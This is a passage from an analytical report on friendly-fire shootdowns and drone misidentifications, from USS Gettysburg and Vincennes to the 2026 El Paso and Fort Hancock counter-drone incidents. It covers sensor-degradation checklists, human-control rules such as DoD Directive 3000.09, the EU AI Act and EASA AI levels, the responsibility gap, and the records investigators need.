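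Those people lacked information they should have had. Shukla writes that in the last five hours the IFF system failed and had to be reset five times, and nobody reported it up the chain of command. The strike group's standing orders required working IFF on every ship, so its staff had no reason to suspect a failure. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, investigators also criticised crew members for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, a form of automation bias.

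Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that other watchstanders across the group had the information and time to prevent the shootdown. They failed to provide "forceful backup", the navy's term for insisting when a colleague or superior seems to be wrong. According to Eyer's sources, one operator on the cruiser had briefly received a correct encrypted reply from the jet, another recognised the jet from its radar signals but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and someone on the carrier announced on the air-defence circuit that it was friendly but did not persist.

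Commanders had made the error more likely well before that night. They cut a planned ten-day exercise for the group to two days because there was no oiler to refuel the ships. The cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It took no part in planning the strike, and Shukla reports that its crew had only a few printed slides from the briefing, without the plan for the defensive fighters. He also argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work, and that tighter control was needed because of known faults in IFF and data links.

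The captain decided to fire. Investigators called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. They concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot.

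Eyer disagrees about where most of the blame belongs. He argues that the navy delivered software with serious faults and didn't tell the ship about them, which made the engagement "inevitable". But he also writes that the crew might have averted it by following its own procedures, and the two claims conflict. The finding that others had enough information and time is strong evidence that the engagement wasn't inevitable. Eyer's criticism of the software has better support, because a navy officer later told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", not just this cruiser.

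### Repairs and undisclosed discipline

The navy released the investigation on 4 December 2025. Its public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. It doesn't mention the IFF or Link 16 faults, which were a large part of the cause.

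Officials told reporters that the navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that Gettysburg and many other American warships use. They also described 15 new training initiatives. The published accounts include no test results for the repaired software, such as the share of friendly replies that it now displays correctly.

The navy has not disclosed who was disciplined or how, and the public version of the report omits names and punishments. A senior officer said that the navy had taken action "across all the operators involved" but that he felt no obligation to publish the results.

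Hodges had been in command since February 2023 and handed over on 30 January 2025. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) described the handover as on schedule. The navy's own notice, DVIDS's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025), uses "relieved" in the ordinary naval sense, in which every new captain relieves the last. TWZ and Air Force Times both write that he "was relieved", which can sound like a dismissal. Eyer writes that the navy did not fire Hodges, but that his career is over anyway.

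Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and its lack of practice. Each problem might have seemed tolerable by itself, but the cruiser had both faulty IFF and an unrehearsed crew, so neither the equipment nor the crew could compensate for the other's weakness.

### Vincennes: correct data, wrong report

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch.

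Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry for the US military found from the ship's data tapes that the airliner was climbing and sending a civil transponder code, while crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. Fogarty attributed the mistaken reports largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack.

Some later analysts suspect that the crew confused track numbers. The ships' shared system had given the airliner a new number and reused its old one for another aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who asked for the height under the old number would have received the other aircraft's height. Either way, the error was hard to notice because the large screens didn't show height. An operator had to read it as a figure on a small screen and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

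The identification checks failed as well. One operator reported a military IFF code. According to the inquiry, he had probably left the equipment set to the distance of the airport after the airliner had flown on, and so picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew checked an airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. They got no answer to their radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

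Gettysburg's crew lacked data that should have been on their screens. The crew of Vincennes had the decisive figure, the airliner's altitude, on theirs, and a second person reading it aloud from the airliner's current track might have stopped the launch.

### The Patriots of 2003: a wrong label that the crew trusted

In the Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado described earlier, the system misclassified the aircraft, and the army had trained its crews to trust the system. Another Tornado from the same mission had landed safely just ahead of it. Shukla reports that the British inquiry also blamed missing communications equipment, which left the Patriot crew without a wider picture of the airspace.

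Shukla believes that a deliberate pause could have led to a correct classification, either by the system or through other sources. That is plausible, but a crew with no outside contact would have spent most of the pause looking at the same wrong label. The pause would have been much more useful if the crew could have radioed someone who knew which aircraft were returning.

On 2 April 2003, less than two weeks later, a Patriot unit shot down an American F-18 after the system classified it as a ballistic missile. The pilot was killed. Two such errors by Patriot systems so close together suggest that warning individual crews to be careful was not enough.

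### Flight 752: a launcher facing the wrong way

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but had not closed its airspace to airliners.

Iran's accident investigators reported that the crew failed to realign the mobile launcher with north after moving it, which left it more than 100 degrees off. To the operator, an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching the city from the southwest. He tried to report the target, but the message didn't reach the coordination centre, and he fired without the required approval. A second missile followed about 30 seconds later.

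An error of 105 degrees puts an object 10 kilometres away almost 16 kilometres from its true position. Flight plans and civil transponders then help little, because nothing on the screen is where a scheduled flight should be. Other airliners had left Tehran that morning, and comparing any of them with its known route would have revealed the error.

Canada, which lost many citizens and residents in the crash, had its own forensic team examine the evidence. The team found no sign that Iran had planned to shoot down the airliner, but held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for the decisions that put civilian flights at risk.

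### The losses of 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), CENTCOM, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, attributed the losses to a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences and promised an investigation. All six crew members ejected and survived.

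The statement did not identify what had hit the jets. Within a day or so, people familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter and that a ground-launched missile was no longer the leading theory. It was not clear whether the American jets had their IFF transponders on. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that data from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, also listed the three as friendly-fire losses, but that classification does not establish the cause.

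Some commentators went further than this evidence allows. Three days after the shootdown, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) used it as a warning about AI in weapons, while acknowledging that nobody had yet explained how it happened. The article raises reasonable questions about whether the jets replied to IFF and whether the other side recognised the replies. But it cites no finding that software misidentified the jets, and if a fighter pilot fired, the error may have been in eyesight, procedure or communication.

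Still less is known about the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Two days later, CENTCOM gave a preliminary explanation, blaming "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after a series of Iranian drone and missile threats. Its statement doesn't mention automation. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, describe the explanation as the military's first in public. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. A full investigation is under way.

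On the same day, the Pentagon announced that "incorrect targeting" would replace "friendly fire" in its official terminology, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026). The new term is less useful for learning from errors because it could cover a crew that mistook a friend for an enemy, a crew that selected the wrong track, and a weapon that followed the wrong aircraft. Each needs a different remedy. Under either term, the record should include what the system displayed, what the crew believed and whether identification equipment was working.

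### A checklist for degraded sensors

A crew should run these checks at the start of each watch, after any fault or reset, and whenever someone moves a sensor or reduces its coverage. The checks also suit an airport that might mistake a police helicopter for a hostile drone, although it would respond with a closure or a patrol.

1. Show the health of every sensor and link on the main screen. The display should include the time of the last good reply and the number of faults in the past day, and the outgoing watch should read these aloud to the next. To test the equipment, count replies from aircraft whose identity is already certain. If 3 of 12 don't answer, the system is losing about a quarter of replies. Ten answers out of ten are reassuring, but still leave a loss rate of up to about 26% plausible. For alignment, compare an airliner's radar position with the one it broadcasts.

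2. Write down beforehand what changes when identification fails. Once the loss rate passes an agreed limit, a missing reply should leave a track "unidentified" and should not count towards calling it hostile. The crew then needs some positive sign of a threat, such as a missile's speed and height. Where time allows, the commander should switch from a veto to explicit approval. The same caution applies to tracks that reappear after a gap, because they may have lost a friendly label. Commanders have to accept that this rule can delay the response to a real missile, and should decide in advance how much delay they can afford.

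3. Make one independent check. A named person should keep a count of friendly aircraft in the air, adding each take-off and subtracting each landing, and should have a direct voice line to the people controlling them. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the carrier's landing controllers were already in contact with the first jet. The question "Do you have anyone on approach?" doesn't depend on IFF, the data link or the fusion computer. At an airport, the equivalent is a call to the control tower.

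4. Practise the stop order. Anyone on watch should be able to give it, in one fixed phrase on every voice circuit, and it should take effect at once. Only a named officer should be able to lift it. Supervisors can time the drill from the first sign of a mistake until the last station confirms that it has stopped. Gettysburg's second missile followed the first by about 40 seconds, so a crew that needs a minute is too slow. The drill should sometimes take place with the data link down and several people talking at once, and should also measure how quickly the crew can resume its defence if the stop order was the mistake.

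## Deciding who has authority and who answers for errors

Permission to act and orders to stop are useful only if everyone on watch knows who may give them. In February 2026, three U.S. agencies had not settled who could use a counter-drone laser near the Texas border or whom they had to tell first. Within about two weeks, border officials fired at what was probably a party balloon, and soldiers shot down a U.S. government drone.

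### The balloon near El Paso

In the second week of February, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a laser near Fort Bliss, an army base close to El Paso's airport. Officials believed the target was a Mexican cartel's drone. The laser was on loan from the Pentagon, and DefenseScoop's *Customs and Border Protection personnel — not U.S. troops — used military laser* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved the transfer. A military task force trained CBP staff to use the laser but had no authority of its own to shoot down drones in that area.

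The FAA, which is responsible for the safety of American airspace, had not agreed to this. It was due to discuss the laser with the Pentagon later that month, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Late on 10 February, the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, then lifted it within hours. Airlines cancelled 14 flights, and some medical flights had to land elsewhere. The mayor heard about the closure only after the FAA's alert went out.

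The accounts conflict on almost everything else. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced that the government had stopped an incursion by cartel drones. Within a day, officials instead blamed tests of the laser (Crellin, 2026, *El Paso flights resume after anti-drone laser testing*). An unnamed official told NPR that CBP had shot down a balloon made of Mylar, a shiny plastic film (Boise State Public Radio, 2026, *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*). Another told Fox News that the military had fired, but *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues) cites sources who said CBP was in control. A congressional aide mentioned four suspected cartel drones in a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post.

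It is unclear whether the laser hit anything. Several outlets reported that it brought an object down, but Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) states that the shot did not hit a target. The claim that the object was a balloon has the most support, since sources spoke to several news organisations separately, but nearly all of them were anonymous. None of these accounts identifies the sensor that first detected the object, or the person or software that labelled it a drone.

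The agencies also disagreed about the law. The Pentagon and CBP told congressional aides that they could use the laser without the FAA's prior approval. A Pentagon nominee, Mark Ditlevson, told senators that 14 months of coordination had preceded its use. Senator Tammy Duckworth replied in a letter that the same statute requires the Pentagon and the FAA to assess the risk to the airspace beforehand (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026). She added that the FAA said it never received the data it needed for that assessment. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in a closed briefing that "it was not well coordinated".

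Both sides could have read the statute in good faith, because a duty to assess a risk together is not the same as a right to forbid the action. An agency that can't forbid the action but is still responsible for the safety of airliners has one strong measure left, closing the airspace, which is roughly what the FAA did.

### The border agency's own drone

The second incident happened near Fort Hancock, about 80 kilometres southeast of El Paso. Soldiers from the border task force saw a drone in military airspace, judged it to be a threat and shot it down. The drone belonged to CBP. This time the soldiers had authority to act, but CBP had not told them about the flight, according to DefenseScoop's *Troops downed Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas*. That article and Shepardson date the shootdown to 25 February, while Ding (2026), in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser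 tests in New Mexico*, dates it to 26 February, the day the FAA closed the surrounding airspace.

Accounts of the FAA's part also conflict. One of DefenseScoop's sources said the military had coordinated the laser's use with the FAA, but Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure* cites a New York Times report that the FAA approved neither use. Daily Herald's *US military used a laser to shoot down a Border Protection drone* points out that the three agencies' joint statement about a "seemingly threatening" drone did not name any agency as responsible.

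The two errors came at different steps. If the El Paso object was a balloon, classification failed, and a better camera picture might have prevented the shot. At Fort Hancock, the soldiers correctly classified the object as a drone but failed to identify whose it was. A sharper picture might not have helped them, since a government drone can look much like a smuggler's, but a list of friendly flights or a telephone call would have helped.

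The soldiers also had reason to expect smugglers. Officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or about 150 a day. Where hostile drones are that common, a crew will tend to assume any unannounced drone is hostile, so the agencies that fly there have more reason to announce their flights.

### What the agencies changed afterwards

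On 4 March, officials from the agencies briefed senators privately. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said afterwards that coordination "fell far below what should have happened" (DefenseScoop's *Senators criticize agencies over dual counter-drone incidents in Texas after briefing* (2026)). Three days later, the Pentagon and the FAA began two days of tests in New Mexico. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026), testers aimed the laser at part of an old Boeing 767 and flew aircraft behind simulated targets, to check that the laser would not fire when it detected an aircraft's signal.

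At one point the laser shut itself off, and the testers didn't know why until they worked out that it had detected an unrelated aircraft approaching Albuquerque, miles away. The shut-off had worked, but the screen should have shown the crew the reason.

In April, the FAA (2026) announced that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft and that it had signed a safety agreement with the Pentagon. The military declined to release the agreement's text. Soldiers and CBP staff also trained together at Fort Bliss that month (Opromolla, 2026, *Joint Task Force-Southern Border, CBP conduct counter-drone training*).

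The tests dealt with the danger to airliners, the FAA's main concern, but did much less to address mistaken targets. A party balloon sends no signal, so the automatic shut-off could not have prevented the first shot. It could have prevented the second only if CBP's drone had been sending a signal that the laser recognised.

The military used the laser on drones again in August. DefenseScoop's *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year, border task force shoots down* reports that the task force shot down three drones it linked to cartels, but doesn't give the place or the model. By early September the total was 11, and officials told CBS News (2026) that they now coordinated regularly with the FAA. They also said the number of drones probing part of the border had fallen by about 75%. That may show that the laser deters smugglers, but it doesn't show how carefully the crews identify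 what they shoot at.

The widest change came in November, when five federal departments signed a memorandum on counter-drone work. Singsit (2026) reports in *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* that the memorandum includes a process for evaluating equipment before deployment. Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, links the memorandum to a recent surge of unauthorised drones over sensitive sites.

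A public explanation of what happened in February has taken longer. In March, Duckworth asked the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of three departments for a joint investigation. In June, Representative Gabe Vasquez was still trying to make the Pentagon report on its coordination with the other agencies (Lopez (2026), in *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

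### Which rules reach a system that only advises

Most rules on human control cover weapons or particular civilian uses of AI. Often neither kind of rule covers a system that detects objects and advises people, even when somebody acts on its advice within seconds.

| Rule | Status | Does it reach a system that only detects and advises? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 version | Only as part of a weapon system |
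| US counter-drone statutes | In force; Congress widened them in late 2025 | Depends mostly on the sensor |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Start postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Sometimes in civilian use, never in purely military use |
| European aviation safety agency's AI levels | Guidance from 2024; formal rules proposed in November 2025 | Yes, in the aviation systems that the agency regulates |
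| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Experts' mandate ran up to a review conference in November 2026 | No |

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. It calls for realistic testing, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Some new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials.

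The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, such as a radar that only warns a base of drones. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds and tracks possible targets, points them out to the operator and leaves the choice to the operator. Detection software built into a weapon is therefore covered, even though the same software would not be if it sent its alerts to a separate crew by radio.

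The directive also binds only the Pentagon. When the Pentagon lends a weapon to another department, as it did to CBP, its rules on how operators use the weapon don't automatically apply to the borrower. A loan agreement can name the rules that still apply and the person who checks that operators follow them.

**US counter-drone law.** Federal statutes give the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and Energy power to detect and stop certain drones, and require them to coordinate with the FAA. Few others could stop a drone until late 2025, when Congress extended the power to some state and local police. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell notes that these police must first be trained and certified under regulations that two departments have to write. She also writes that using the laser at El Paso without adequate coordination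 "likely violated the law".

For detection alone, the legal risk depends on the type of sensor. In 2020, four federal bodies, including the FAA and the Justice Department, advised private buyers that radar, cameras and microphones are less likely to break federal surveillance law than equipment that records or decodes the signals between a drone and its pilot. Intercepting those signals can count as wiretapping. A stadium can therefore probably watch for drones with a camera, but should ask a lawyer before buying a radio receiver that reads a drone's data.

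The statutes deal mainly with coordination between the defender and the FAA. A crew could comply with them fully and still not know about another agency's friendly drone, so planners have to arrange for agencies to share that information.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of AI systems classed as high-risk to design them so that human overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

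These duties were due to start in August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a navy's mine-hunting software. It does cover civilian threat detection, but does not always class it as high-risk. The listed high-risk uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, which could cover a drone detector that protects a power station. They also include systems that detect people for border control. An airport's drone detector does not clearly fit any of the listed uses. For aviation security equipment, the Act instead requires EU officials to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write detailed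 aviation rules. An airport that wants Article 14's protections in the meantime can write them into its contract.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how much authority people keep. At level 1, the AI gathers and analyses information for a person (1A) or helps them decide (1B). At level 2, the AI and a person work as a team, and the AI carries out decisions under the person's direction (2A) or supervision (2B). At level 3, the AI decides and acts, and people step in only when alerted (3A) or don't supervise it at all (3B). EASA's first proposal for formal rules, published in November 2025, covers levels 1 and 2.

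Under EASA's scheme, an airport system that shows a labelled track would be level 1A, and one that recommends closing the runway would be level 1B. The scheme fits advisory systems better than the other rules do, but EASA's remit does not cover police equipment or most private detectors. A single level for a whole system can mislead, as the term "in the loop" can, so buyers should ask for a level for each function.

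Since 2017, a UN group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The group had to finish in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its draft describes weapons that can identify or select a target and attack it without a person intervening. That description does not cover a system that only detects and advises, even if a crew relies on it heavily.

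### The responsibility gap

There may be nobody to answer for an error because no rule assigns responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a deeper reason in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they know how it will behave and can control it. But a machine that learns from data may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias argued that holding either of them responsible would then be unjust, and that society has to accept this gap or stop using such machines.

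Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, neither the programmers, the commander nor the machine can fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, the commander didn't choose the target, and punishing the machine would mean nothing because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

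Even when a system only advises and a person makes the decision, no one person may meet both of Matthias's conditions, control and knowledge. An operator who sees only a red symbol controls the decision through a button but lacks the knowledge needed to judge the label. The engineer who trained the classifier knows its weaknesses but has no control over the operator's decision.

### Blame and the nearest person

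In practice, somebody usually gets the blame for an error. In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish argued that in a highly automated system this is the nearest human operator, whom she called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

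One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Official findings and press reports stressed the operators' mistakes, although a control panel light had misled them. The light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. An operator who trusts a "no threat" label from a faulty sensor is in much the same position.

The idea shouldn't excuse every operator. People sometimes ignore clear evidence, and the navy's investigators faulted Gettysburg's captain as well as failures higher up. It is fairer to assign responsibility according to what each person could have known and changed at the time.

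| What went wrong | What investigators should look for | Who should answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Operator dismissed a real threat | A clear picture on the screen and enough time to look at it | Operator |
| Operator accepted a wrong label | No picture, or too many alerts to check | Those who bought the display and set the staffing |
| Software failed in a known way | A test report that lists the weakness | Whoever approved its use in those conditions |
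| Software failed in an unknown way | A test plan that left those conditions out | Supplier and test team |
| Crew mistook a friendly aircraft for a threat | A flight list or message that didn't arrive | The unit that flew, and whoever kept the list |

Several rows of the table can apply to one error. For Fort Hancock, the questions start with the last row, under which CBP would have to explain why it announced nothing, and the task force why it had no routine for asking.

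### Two conditions for meaningful control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control that apply whether or not a person presses the button. Tracking requires that the whole system of people and machines can take in and respond to the reasons and facts that ought to change the outcome. Tracing requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who helped design or use the system, understands what it can do, and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

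Judged by these conditions, control failed at Fort Hancock, even though trained people with legal authority made the decision. Tracking failed because the crew had no channel for learning the most relevant fact, that the drone belonged to the government. Tracing is doubtful too, since nobody has publicly accepted the task of matching CBP's flights with the aircraft the soldiers detect.

An organisation can't satisfy tracing through the common shortcut of having a junior officer sign for a system that the officer doesn't understand. A weakness of both conditions is that neither comes with a measurement. People will disagree about which facts are relevant and how much understanding is enough, so a buyer has to turn both conditions into testable requirements. For example, one requirement could be that a friendly flight announced by another agency appears on the operator's screen within a minute.

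### Holding commanders, buyers and developers responsible

Critics of the idea of a responsibility gap reply that existing rules hold enough people responsible. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions belongs to the people in the chain of command who set the conditions for its use. The laws of war require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Employers are liable for careless staff, and manufacturers for defective products.

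The best argument for this reply is that people can foresee an error rate even when they can't foresee each error. An airport that approves a threshold expecting 100 false alarms a day doesn't know which gulls will cause them, but it has accepted all of them. Companies that run trains and hospitals answer for risks in the same way. If nobody measured the error rate before the system went into service, identifiable people are responsible for that failure too.

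This deals with much, but not all, of Matthias's argument. A detector may fail in conditions that a careful team had no reason to test. Then perhaps nobody is to blame, as with some accidents that don't involve software, but the organisation can still owe compensation.

The existing rules, as written, are also weaker than the reply suggests. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build the combat system aboard Vincennes. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the case because the law bars such claims when they arise from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. A 1988 Supreme Court decision also gives American makers of military equipment a defence against claims over its design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them,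 and the maker warned the government of the dangers it knew about.

Civilian suppliers are more exposed to liability. A new EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers injury and some property damage, but not an airline's losses when an airport closes needlessly, so the airport has to cover those losses in its contracts.

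The people involved in an error can usually be found, at least in principle. Whether anyone holds them responsible depends on the applicable law, who investigates, and whether the evidence still exists.

### What the record must hold

An investigator should be able to reconstruct a decision as it looked to the person who made it, which requires six kinds of record. The right-hand column shows what an investigator could establish from each about the two Texas incidents.

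| Record | What it contains | Question it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Video, radar echoes, sound and radio signals from before the label | Was the El Paso object a balloon, and did the laser hit it? |
| Software version | Version of every component, plus its settings | Did software or a person first call the object a drone? |
| Threshold | The limit in force and the score that passed it | How strong was the evidence when the alarm came? |
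| What was on screen | A recording of the display, including hidden layers and warnings | Did anything at Fort Hancock mark the drone as friendly? |
| Operator actions | Clicks, camera movements, calls and reasons given, with times | Did anyone look closer or ask another agency? |
| Authorisation | Who approved the action, under what power, and who had been told | Did the FAA know about either shot beforehand? |

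Engineers sometimes leave out the screen recording because they can rebuild the display from the data, but the rebuilt display may differ from what the operator saw. A message may have arrived four seconds late, a panel may have covered the map, or the operator may have switched off a layer. Those details often determine whether an error was reasonable.

The records need one shared clock, or nobody can tell whether a warning came before or after a decision. They also need protection against later changes. A common method adds a short code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code, so changing an old entry breaks every later code. If another organisation holds a copy of the latest code, the owner cannot recalculate the whole chain unnoticed.

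Storage costs are manageable for video. A camera that records 5 megabits a second produces about 54 gigabytes a day. If the example airport keeps five minutes of video around each of its 105 daily alarms, it stores about 20 gigabytes a day, or 3.5 terabytes over 180 days. Raw radar signals take up far more space, so an airport may have to keep only the detections and a short stretch of raw data around each alarm.

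Saving only the alarms would lose the evidence of every miss, so the system also needs to keep everything for a few days, and staff need a way to stop the deletion when a pilot reports a drone that raised no alarm. The airport should test its records, for example by having someone who wasn't on duty pick an alarm once a month and try to reconstruct the decision from the records alone.

It also matters who reads the record. International rules for civil air accidents separate the safety investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent another accident, from any proceedings about blame. The same separation suits detection errors, because operators are more likely to speak openly under it. The investigators should not work for any of the organisations involved. At Fort Hancock, the only joint public account came from the three agencies whose coordination was in question.

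### Privacy limits on the record

A system that monitors the sky also records people. Its cameras film gardens and car parks, its microphones may pick up speech, and it can receive the serial number and pilot's position that many drones broadcast. Most of those pilots are, at worst, breaking a local rule.

Under American law, when the Department of Homeland Security or the Justice Department uses its counter-drone powers to intercept signals to or from a drone, it must delete the records within 180 days unless it needs them for a purpose such as an investigation, prosecution or lawsuit. The Danish police spent nine months on the Copenhagen drone case. Under a similar limit, a case that long would depend on somebody marking the records for keeping before the deadline.

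EU data protection law sets no single retention period, but an organisation may keep personal data only as long as its stated purpose requires. Under European regulators' guidance on video cameras, the justification should be stronger the longer footage is kept, especially beyond 72 hours. The AI Act, by contrast, will require users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Organisations can reconcile the two because a log of labels, scores and clicks contains much less about passers-by than the video does.

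An airport could delete ordinary video after three days, keep clips of alarms for six months and keep the event log longer. It can black out windows and gardens in the stored picture, as long as the masked areas don't include sky where a drone might appear. It can limit microphones to recording the frequencies that rotors produce, though this would also remove sounds that might explain a false alarm. The airport should also log every viewing of stored footage.

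Operators have a claim to privacy too. A record of every click and pause shows how a person works, and a manager could use it to rank staff by speed. Operators who expect that will clear alerts quickly and give whatever reason looks best, which makes the record unreliable as evidence. The people who run the system should therefore agree with operators beforehand on who may read these logs and for what purpose, with an exception for serious misconduct.
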